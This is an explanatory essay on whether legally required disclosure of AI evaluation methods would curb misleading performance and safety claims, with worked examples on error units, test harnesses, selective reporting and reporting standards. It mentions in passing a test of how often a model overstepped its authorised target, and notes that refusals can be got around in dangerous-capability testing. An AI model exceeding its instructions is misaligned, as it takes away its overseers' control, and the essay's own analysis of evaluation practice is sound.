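# Mandated disclosure of AI evaluation methods: can it curb misleading claims?

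## Evaluation claims and the case for compelling disclosure of method

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish figures on how well and how safely those systems perform, such as a score on a mathematics test, the rate of errors per document, or the share of trials in which a system overstepped its instructions. An evaluation claim is a public statement based on such a test. The meaning of a figure depends on the developer's choices, such as what to count as an error and what to divide the errors by. Mandated disclosure of evaluation methods is a legal duty to publish those choices. Supporters hope that developers who must show how they got a number will make fewer misleading claims with it. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from older disclosure rules in medicine, finance and consumer products, because few such rules for AI have been in force for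 long.

An evaluation is, broadly, any organised test of an AI system, though usage varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the word for a single set of tasks for a model, while noting in a footnote that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. The broad sense is useful because it also covers tests that involve people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that randomly assign human participants to work with or without AI, whereas benchmark evaluations check a model's outputs against a fixed test set.

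A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare systems. The metric is the rule that turns the outcomes into a number. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples accuracy and "pass@1", the share of problems that a system solves at the first attempt. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they stand for, and warns that evaluators may not make clear which they mean. A rate also needs a unit of count to divide by, such as words, statements, documents or patients. Any score depends on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and settings used to run the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that people who confuse a metric with the quality they set out to measure risk losing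 the ability to ask whether the metric suits that quality.

The most visible evaluation claims appear on marketing pages and in launch charts. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, has a row of benchmark scores. OpenAI also claims there that, on a test it built itself, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for an earlier model running without its production safeguards. It is not clear from the wording whether Astra also ran without safeguards. More technical claims appear in the model reports that developers publish alongside their models, also called model cards, system cards or safety cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe that companies use results in these reports to support important claims about a model's risk, and that the reports frequently omit basic details of method.

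Most people who rely on evaluation claims could not reconstruct them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft testing guidance, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators also use these reports, and the public sees the headline figures in the news. Reuel and colleagues complain that results often come without the context readers need, which leaves interpretation "to those least well positioned to perform it".

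### One error rate, six duties

Suppose a company sells software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes, and its website claims an error rate of 0.5%. (Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, arose from claims of this general kind.) Suppose the company tested 1,000 draft notes of about 40 statements each, and reviewers found 200 false statements spread over 150 notes. The claim is true, because 200 out of about 40,000 statements is 0.5%. But 15% of the notes contained at least one false statement, and that figure would probably be more useful to a doctor, who has to sign whole notes.

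Method disclosure would require the company to publish how it defined and computed its figure, including what its reviewers treated as an error, whether omissions counted, that it divided by the number of statements, and how it chose the 1,000 appointments. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of such disclosure as stating how testers process, score and aggregate a model's outputs and, where humans do the grading, what criteria and instructions they had. The buyer would learn that 0.5% is a rate per statement but would not learn the 15%, because that is a result.

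A duty to publish results would require the company to disclose the 15% figure, if the rule covered results per note, and might also require separate figures for cardiology and paediatrics. The company could still comply without explaining what it counted as an error.

Neither duty deals with timing. The company may have tried four definitions of "error" and kept the one that gave the most favorable result, and even an honest description of that definition would not reveal this. Registration addresses the problem by having the company file a dated plan before the test that names errors per statement as its main measure. Anyone can later compare the plan with the claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already treats advance registration as best practice for AI evaluations, although its version asks evaluators to document and approve the plan, not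 necessarily to file it publicly.

Under a substantiation duty, the company must hold adequate evidence for the 0.5% figure before it makes the claim. It does not have to show the evidence to customers, only to a regulator that asks for it. If the company has no such evidence, it has broken the rule even if the figure is correct.

A standard test would remove the seller's choice of method. The rule would define an error and specify the denominator and the recordings to use, and every seller of note-writing software who wanted to quote an error rate would have to quote the one from that test. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, argue that only government can require comparable metrics, format and timing. Their example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants must display a grade of A, B or C based on an inspector's 100-point checklist and cannot substitute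 their own measure of hygiene.

Finally, the company might have to submit to an audit, in which an outsider examines the test or runs a new one. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes methods that range from reading the code to using real or simulated users to check how a system treats them. An audit may give the auditor full access but the public only a verdict. McCaslin and colleagues propose combining audit and disclosure for tests of chemical and biological capability, where full publication could help someone build a weapon. The developer would leave the sensitive details out of the model report, give them to an independent body, and include that body's statement in the report.

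These duties overlap in practice. A registered plan is a dated statement of method, and an auditor has to get the method from someone. The differences between the duties matter when something goes wrong. The note-writing company could disclose its method perfectly and still have run a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues accept this limit in their own reporting standard, which covers the quality of the reporting but not the quality of the test.

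### The argument in four premises

The case for compelling developers to disclose method, in the expectation that their claims will become less misleading, needs four things to be true.

1. Many misleading claims depend on choices of method that the reader cannot see.
2. A legal duty gets those choices stated fully and truthfully.
3. Someone competent reads the statement and acts on it.
4. That reaction costs the developer enough to change its claims.

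The argument needs every premise to hold, so a moderately confident supporter should be less confident in the conclusion than in any single premise. As an illustration, someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all of them together about a 24% chance. Each premise could also hold for some kinds of claim and fail for others.

GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of hidden choices. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI system has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and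 condensed long conversations. Depending on the model's reasoning effort setting, the standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the other score from 96.7% to 99.9%. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page reports the 99.9% without naming the harness. Neither score is false, and ARC Prize defends both, one as a comparison of models under the same minimal conditions and the other as a measure of what a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. But a reader who saw only one score would get a very different idea of the model from a reader who saw only the other.

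Gaps in reporting are common, too. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. In 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold. These findings are only suggestive, because a missing setting does not make a claim misleading and scores can diverge for other reasons.

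Evidence that misleading claims mostly come from something other than undisclosed methods would count against the premise. The claims might be plain falsehoods, or phrases with no definite test behind them, such as OpenAI's "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A claim might also mislead people even when its method is already public. The Astra case is a problem for the premise on this last point, because ARC Prize published both setups itself. Within three days, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) had reported the gap in the press, so its readers learned of it without a new law.

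Whether a legal duty produces full and true statements depends partly on who can check them. Fung and colleagues describe ineffective US state laws that required hospitals to disclose medical errors. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took extensive investigation and expert judgement, and few people were present when errors happened, so officials could hardly enforce accurate reporting. An AI developer's internal tests share some of these features. A duty to disclose would not produce full and true statements if developers ignored it, filed false accounts that nobody could catch, or used boilerplate that satisfied the rule without giving specifics. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

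Irrelevance and incomprehensibility are also the main threats to the premise that a competent person reads the statement and acts on it. The 2004 paper models disclosure as an "action cycle" in which an organisation publishes information, users notice and change what they do, and the organisation notices their response and changes in turn. The cycle tends to work only where the information fits into decisions people already make. Diners see a restaurant's grade in the window as they reach the door, and research on Los Angeles found that revenue rose for high-graded restaurants and fell for those with a C. Surveys on hospital report cards suggest that most patients ignore them and keep asking their doctors and families. The reader of an AI method statement need not be an ordinary consumer; one hospital purchasing team, rival company, journalist or regulator might be enough. Evidence that such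 people do not open the statements, or that they open them and buy the same product at the same price, would count against the premise.

The last link is how strongly developers react. Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure rules that merely have effects from effective ones, which alter choices in ways that significantly further the policy's aim. When manufacturers had to report toxic pollution, some cut emissions, while others made "paper" changes to their definitions or estimation methods. Similarly, an AI developer might rewrite its method statement but leave the headline figure unchanged. It might also stop publishing the figure, which would remove a misleading claim but also some information. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article on rules that force polluters to release information, concludes that such rules often fail to change behaviour, and that those that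 work through legal mechanisms are more promising than those that rely on persuasion or economic pressure. If that carries over to AI, the most important readers of a method disclosure are those with the power to bring a legal case.

### What accountability adds to transparency

Political scientists distinguish transparency from accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a particular person or body such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency helps by giving the forum material, but it isn't enough for accountability because a document addressed to the public may get no scrutiny from any particular forum.

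Scholars disagree somewhat about how severe the consequences must be. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens also includes the possibility of sanctions in the definition but prefers the milder word "consequences" so that it covers ombudsmen, who in many countries get wrongs put right even though they cannot punish anyone. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, adds that the forum needs standards to judge by. A regulator who asks how a company counted its errors, for example, needs some view of which ways of counting are acceptable to judge the answer. Dhar and colleagues are more practical and ask developers to name the team that handles challenges to a reported result, publish deadlines for responding, and correct what turns out to be wrong.

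For the note-writing tool, transparency alone would mean a web page stating that the company divides by statements, which a hospital buyer might or might not find. Accountability would mean that the hospital or a state attorney general could ask why the company divides by statements when doctors sign notes, and that a poor answer could lead to a lost contract or a penalty. According to Bovens, the penalty need not be imposed to have an effect, because people who expect an unfavourable judgement often adjust beforehand. A company that expected competent questioning might therefore correct its claim before anyone read the method statement, but only while it believed the questioning might come.

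## How a true figure can mislead

The first premise in the case for disclosure is that many misleading claims depend on choices of method that the reader cannot see. But claims also mislead in other ways, and a published method would expose only some of them. The table sorts misleading claims by cause, though one claim can have several.

| Cause | Example | Would method disclosure expose it? |
|---|---|---|
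| Definition of the metric | Counting only "severe" errors | Yes, if the developer gives the working definition and not just the metric's name |
| Unit of count | Errors per word, for documents that people read whole | Yes, and readers can convert the rate if they know how long the documents are |
| Test setup | Giving one model a better memory than its rivals | Usually, though readers may not know how much the setup matters |
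| Choice among several runs | Publishing the best of ten scores | Only if the developer has to account for the other nine |
| Missing uncertainty or comparison | "0%" from a handful of trials; a score with no human score beside it | Partly: the number of trials reveals the uncertainty, but a comparison needs another result |
| A benchmark that does not measure what the developer claims | A puzzle score offered as proof of general intelligence | Partly: readers can examine the test but have to judge its relevance themselves |
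| Test items seen in training | A model that has already met the questions | Rarely, because the developer may not know |
| Fabrication | An invented score | No, although a detailed false account is easier to catch than a vague one |

Most documented cases come from benchmarks that outsiders could rerun. These cases show that a particular cause of misleading figures exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

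### What counts as an error, and per what

Consider a second hypothetical tool, one that summarises patients' records for doctors. Its developer tests it on 1,000 summaries, each of 300 words and 20 statements, or 300,000 words and 20,000 statements in all. Reviewers find 50 false statements in 40 of the summaries and judge 3 of the 50 to be severe. The developer can now choose between several true figures:

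- 4% of summaries contain a false statement (40 out of 1,000).
- 0.25% of statements are false (50 out of 20,000).
- There are 0.3 severe errors per 100 summaries, or 0.3% (3 out of 1,000).
- There is 1 severe error per 100,000 words (3 out of 300,000).

The developer gets from 4% to 1 in 100,000 by making two choices. It counts only severe errors, which removes 47 of the 50 false statements. It then divides by words instead of summaries, which makes the rate look 300 times smaller. If it had kept all 50 errors and still divided by words, it would have had to publish a rate of about 17 errors per 100,000 words instead of 1.

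Disclosing the method helps more with a misleading unit than with a misleading definition. A hospital that knows the rate is per word, and that summaries average 300 words, can work out that about one summary in 333 has a severe error. But it can't calculate the 4% from that, because the rate excludes the other 47 errors. If the definition of "severe" were published, the hospital would at least know that there were milder errors to ask about. It would also see how much the rate depends on the reviewers' judgement. If a stricter reviewer moved three more errors into the severe category, the headline rate would double.

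Even the exact name of a metric can leave out a choice that changes the result. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) compared two systems that extract relations between things mentioned in documents. They measured how much better each system did on relations within a sentence than on relations that span sentences, then rescored the same outputs with a revised answer key, which other researchers had released to restore true relations missing from the original. Under the original key, one system's gap was 0.031 larger than the other's on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the revised key, it was 0.005 smaller.

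The difference under the revised key is too small to distinguish from zero, so it is safer to say that the revision erased the lead than that it produced a new leader. Lu and colleagues also had to use retrained versions of the two systems, and they class the result as exploratory. Of the 13 reversals they recorded, 10 came from the threshold rule, which sets how confident a system must be before its answer counts, and none came from changing the scoring formula. A developer could therefore satisfy a loosely worded disclosure rule by naming its formula, while leaving out the threshold and the version of the answer key.

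People sometimes misread a figure even when its definition is public. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, can be mistaken for the share of puzzles solved. The metric compares the number of actions an AI system takes on each level with a human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which leaves out anyone who did not finish. These definitions are already public, so a new duty to publish them would add little.

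### What a handful of errors can support

The summarising tool's rate of 1 severe error per 100,000 words comes from only three errors. If severe errors turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found in a test follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a one-sided 95% upper bound, meaning the true rate at which a test would find three or fewer errors only 5% of the time. With μ for the expected number of errors, the bound solves

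e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.05,

which gives μ ≈ 7.75. Dividing by 300,000 words gives about 2.6 per 100,000. The data are therefore compatible with a true rate more than two and a half times the published one.

The developer might prefer to advertise "under 1 severe error per 100,000 words", which resembles the claims behind the Pieces Technologies settlement. Three errors in 300,000 words cannot support that claim, because they give an estimate of exactly 1 per 100,000. Even a test with no errors would have to be large. If μ errors are expected, the chance of finding none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% at μ ≈ 3. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 independent units to expect three errors.

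The hypothetical test contains 300,000 words, so a clean result would only just support the claim if severe errors occurred independently of one another. But a tool that misreads one laboratory result may repeat the mistake throughout a summary. If each bad summary typically contained three severe errors, 1,000 clean summaries would rule out only rates above about 3 per 100,000 words. To promise fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 *summaries*, the developer would need about 300,000 clean summaries, 300 times as many as it tested.

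Disclosure is quite powerful here because anyone who knows the number of summaries, the number of errors and how the errors clustered can do these calculations. A buyer's statistician would need only a few minutes. Disclosing the number of trials also helps readers interpret safety figures of zero, such as the 0% that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. Zero failures in 100 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%, while zero in 1,000 would be compatible with about 0.3%. That difference matters a lot to anyone deciding how far to trust the model unsupervised.

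A missing comparison is harder to fix by publishing methods. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology benchmarks with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed some improvement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, redrew the chart with human experts' scores added. It showed Gemini outperforming the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. These tests are meant to warn that a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, so scoring about as well as an expert means something very different from improving on last year's model.

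The redrawn chart is also flawed, as its authors point out, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. But the main point stands. No description of how Google ran its own tests would have included the experts' scores, so a disclosure rule would also have to require a comparison.

### The same model under different test setups

That virology test caused a clearer problem in OpenAI's report on its o3 model in April 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

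A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one, a reassuring result in a test for dangerous capabilities. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may no longer have been able to show improvement. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions, so the two sets of scores may differ in more than answer format.

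OpenAI stated that it had used the single-answer form, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so it would be unfair to call this concealment. But readers had no way to know that the choice would hide a nine-point difference. Reed and colleagues want developers to flag departures from a benchmark's normal method and explain their likely effect. OpenAI had done that in the same report for ProtocolQA, another biology benchmark, which it changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Explaining an effect demands more than describing a method, because the developer has to know or find out what would have happened under the other setup.

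ARC-AGI-3 scores have been published for two setups, and the leader differs between them. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, at 100.00% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its 100% with the adapted harness, which carries the model's reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, and Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped even further, from 97.5% to 49.8%.

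This disagreement about setups began before Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public set of games. Both settings were memory features of the kind the adapted harness uses. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its setup. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's official score was 7.8%, but it came from the semi-private set, so the 38.3% and 7.8% scores were measured on different games as well as with different settings.

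The adapted score is closer to what customers using OpenAI's own interface will get. The best adapted run of GPT-6 Astra also cost less, at about $18,800 against $26,100 for the best standard run. In September, ARC Prize began running both setups and promised to label each on its leaderboard.

The two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra also came from different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. With both harnesses set to "high", the gap was even wider, 54.8% against 99.9%. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own code. It warned against comparing those results directly with its human tests because the human players had no such tools.

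OpenAI's launch claim for Astra led to a public dispute even though both setups were already public. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attacked the company for basing a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the 99.9% figure. OpenAI's headline claim misled people, and a duty to publish the method elsewhere would not have changed that.

The premise is more convincing where there is no organisation like ARC Prize. Academic papers that test AI often leave out settings that could change the result. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. It also cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities mattered far more than which version they tested. The academic papers are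 mostly by researchers with nothing to sell, and poor settings tend to make AI look worse than it is. So missing details are not always a sign of marketing, and a disclosure law aimed at developers would not cover these researchers.

### Picking the best of several runs

Developers seldom test a system just once. Suppose a company builds ten variants of a model, each with a 50% chance of getting any given question right, and runs all of them on 500 questions. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 53.4%. By publishing only that score, the company gains 3.4 points without improving the model. A rival that tested an equally good model once would appear to be behind.

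The size of the bonus depends on the assumptions. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores would cut the bonus to about 2.4 points. Testing on 2,000 questions would halve the bonus. Adding variants raises it slowly, and the best of a hundred independent variants would gain about 5.6 points. These amounts are small next to the 30-point gaps that a harness can produce, and they matter most where competing companies' scores are only a point or two apart.

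The company could describe the winning run perfectly without revealing the other nine. An outsider who followed the description might even be falsely reassured. If the model gives the same answers every time, a rerun on the same 500 questions will reproduce the lucky 53.4%, but the expected score on new questions is 50%. A better-drafted rule could require the company to disclose how many variants it tried, but readers would have to trust the answer, which is the reason for registering the test in advance.

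*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, alleged selection of this kind on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The site rates models by asking people to vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The paper found that some companies could test many variants privately and withdraw those they did not want to publish. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the lead-up to the Llama 4 release. It also argued that large companies received far more data from the site than developers of open models did, which could help the large companies train their models to suit the site's voters.

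LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed the findings. It replied that a company does not make the competition unfair to another by submitting more models for testing. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about favouritism, but the statistical bonus exists even when everyone has the same right to try many variants. Votes cast after release can shrink the bonus if they count towards the public rating. Private testing can also legitimately help a developer learn which variant people prefer before choosing one to release. Part of the winner's lead may then be real, unlike in the example of ten equal variants.

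Disclosure can work when the developer states how it selected the scores it reports. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that scored 98.98% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two of Anthropic's models. They explain that they ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher of the two scores, so a rerun could raise a game's score but never lower it. They also label the score as self-reported. Without the selection rule, readers could much more easily mistake 98.98% for one model's score from a single run of each game.

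### When the benchmark measures something else

A well-run test with a fully published method can still be poor evidence for the claim a company attaches to it. Researchers call this a problem of validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a review in which Bean and colleagues examined the validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and made eight recommendations for better design. One of the questions was whether HumanEval, a set of programming problems, is a good measure of coding ability.

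GPT-6 Astra's launch is again a good example. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the "AGI era" at the press briefing. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI, and it repeated the point about Astra. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do. ARC Prize still called the result meaningful progress, and Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. None of this depends on an undisclosed method. To judge how far a good result on puzzle games falls short of a claim about general intelligence, readers need to know what the games are like.

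Readers may not be able to judge a private benchmark at all. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included 33 unpublished "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which it described as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Reed and colleagues could not tell from this description whether the questions tested recall of facts or reasoning and planning. They propose publishing one example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. This form of method disclosure would take little effort and would probably be useful. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% would also have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way from sampling error alone.

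Claims can also go far beyond what was tested, even when the test is valid for its own purpose. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they studied drew conclusions about "AI" as a category when the researchers had tested particular models. The median paper tested models well below the best available at the time. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues point out that a developer's claim that its model supports many languages does not establish which ones the developer tested. In both cases the method section might list the models or languages correctly, but only readers who check it will notice that the abstract or product page claims more.

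### Leaked questions and invented results

A model that saw the test questions during training can score well by remembering answers. The developer may not know this has happened, because training data contain vast amounts of internet text, where people copy and reword benchmark questions. Researchers sometimes expose the questions too. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an audit by Balloccu and colleagues of 255 studies that tested ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to the models in roughly a year. A description of the prompts, scoring and settings would reveal none of this. The developer would have to search its training data and publish what it found, and the search might still miss reworded questions.

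Benchmark makers rely more on secrecy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports top scores only on task sets it does not publish. One of these is fully private and, in theory, cannot leak. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Leaked questions would produce such a gap, but the public games may also be easier. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how the questions are worded. A rule that forced developers to publish every test item would expose bad questions, but it would soon make the good ones useless as tests.

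Method disclosure does least to expose fabrication, the simplest cause of misleading claims, because a company willing to invent a score can also invent a method. Detail does make the lie riskier. If the company names a public benchmark, a model version and the exact settings, a rival can rerun the test, and a regulator has a specific claim to disprove. Outsiders can't rerun an in-house test with secret questions, so catching the company would take access to its records or an employee willing to talk.

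## What a statement of method must contain, and what developers publish now

The practice of publishing a document about a model alongside it dates to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed "model cards". A card would state the model's intended uses, its test data, the performance measures, and the results, broken down by groups of people where that mattered. It also had a section for decision thresholds, the setting behind most of the ranking reversals Lu and colleagues recorded.

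The proposal suited the models of its time. One of its worked examples was a system that detected smiles in photographs, which a short table of error rates can describe fairly well. Developers may run hundreds of tests on a general-purpose model, each with its own prompts and scoring. Dhar and colleagues point out that the 2019 template does not require developers to link each capability to the benchmark, prompt and metric behind it. The template has a heading for ethical considerations but no set place for safety tests. US regulators later made a kind of model card compulsory for some hospital software, but for general-purpose models the name "model card" guarantees very little about what the document contains.

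### The 28 criteria in STREAM

STREAM, the reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, is far more specific. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six categories. Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and most criteria require further details for a full point. The drafters tried to write questions that developers could not answer with boilerplate. For example, they rejected "Does it describe how the test was developed?" and instead asked about the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.

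These tests look for dangerous abilities, so a low score is reassuring. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to get low scores, rather than the usual high ones. They can do so by testing carelessly, which helps explain much of the standard.

**Threat relevance** has three criteria. The developer names the ability and the kind of misuse that the test concerns, states which scores would count as evidence either way, and shows a sample question. McCaslin and colleagues give example answers. In one, science undergraduates score 60% on a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scored lower would very probably lack the dangerous ability, but a higher score would be only weak evidence that the model had it, because picking an answer from a list is easier than helping someone in a laboratory.

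**Test construction, grading and scoring** is the largest category, with nine criteria. They cover the number of questions, the format of the answers and the origin of the answer key. For open-ended answers, the developer follows three criteria if the graders are human and three others if they are automated. In one sample disclosure, three experts graded each response without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Their scores differed on 23% of questions, and after discussion they excluded 7% of responses. A reader who knows this can ask whether the excluded responses were the difficult ones. A developer that uses an AI model as the grader must name it, partly because researchers have found that such graders favour answers from their own model family.

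**Model elicitation** means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Its three criteria cover the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompting and other techniques used. A model that refuses to answer will score badly, but the low score stops being reassuring once somebody finds a way around the refusals. The model answer therefore reports on two versions of an imaginary system, one from before the developer added safeguards and one identical to the public release.

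Under **model performance**, the developer gives typical or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under alternative conditions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met part of this requirement by including labelled confidence intervals for its virology scores. Reed and colleagues found no such intervals for the same test in OpenAI's report on o3 or Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.

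**Baseline performance** has five criteria, three for tests that people also took and two for tests without a human comparison. They exist because a claim such as "above human average" is hard to interpret if the developer does not say whether those humans were, for example, virologists or biology undergraduates.

**Results interpretation** also has five items: the developer's overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, what the developer expects of models in the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. Anthropic's report gave thresholds for individual benchmarks. Reed and colleagues found these informative but still wanted to know what combination of results would have led the company to a higher risk rating.

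### Broader schemas

STREAM covers one kind of test in one area of risk. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards for any benchmark test of a language model. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and grouped them by stage, from design through preparation and execution to maintenance and publication. The working version has 28 fields per benchmark, coincidentally the same number as STREAM's criteria. Software fills them from existing sources, because developers have tended not to fill in new forms by hand.

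Evaluation Cards also records what each score measures and who reported it. For example, it specifies that the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of MATH-500, a particular version of the test, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. This detail is helpful because Reuel and colleagues found GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported them. But the software can only collect published information, so it leaves out most decisions made before a test, such as pilot runs. It also has no proper field yet for checks on leaked questions.

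In January 2026, NIST issued an initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance for people who run automated benchmark evaluations. The draft suggests that developers report how far they believe a score generalises beyond the benchmark's questions, which they easily forget to do.

A statement of method needs a field for the unit of count, even for technical metrics. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared database of test results, gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Some testing software averages the prediction error over words, and some over tokens, the fragments of words that models process. With the total error unchanged, the model Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Lower is better, so a reader who overlooks the unit when comparing two papers could mistake a change of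 unit for an improvement.

### A minimum statement for one claim

A law that required every field in these schemas would probably produce a lot of boilerplate. A shorter list can be based on what a reader needs to convert a figure into a useful unit, see what was counted, work out how uncertain it is, and compare the test with the intended use. The table applies such a list to the hypothetical summarising tool with 1 severe error per 100,000 words. The counts are the same as before, and the other details are invented.

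| Field | An entry of little use | A usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our summariser" | Version 4.2, identical to the version on sale |
| Definition of an error | "Clinically significant inaccuracy" | A false statement that could change treatment within 48 hours; omissions not counted |
| Unit of count | "Per 100,000 words" | Per word of summary; summaries average 300 words and 20 statements |
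| Counts | "Extensive testing" | 3 severe and 47 other false statements, spread over 40 of 1,000 summaries |
| Test items | "Real patient records" | Random sample of adult inpatient records from two hospitals, leaving out the 12% that ran over 50 pages |
| Graders | "Expert review" | Two doctors checked every summary separately; Doctor A found 40 errors, Doctor B found 35, and 25 were on both lists |
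| Test setup | "Standard settings" | Default settings, one attempt per record, no corrections before grading |
| Selection | "Our best model yet" | Three versions tried on the same records; this one had the fewest severe errors |
| Comparison | "Industry-leading" | None; no doctor-written summaries were graded |
| Scope of the claim | "For clinical use" | Adult inpatient records of up to 50 pages |

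The usable entries would fit on one page, and the company would already know all of them if it had run the test properly. When writing their own examples, McCaslin and colleagues similarly found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria.

Several entries would change how a hospital read the claim. The company ignored omissions, so a summary that left out a penicillin allergy would count as perfect. The test excluded the longest records, where a summary is probably most useful and may be most error-prone. The company also used the same 1,000 records to choose the best of three versions and to calculate the rate, which probably makes the rate look better than it should.

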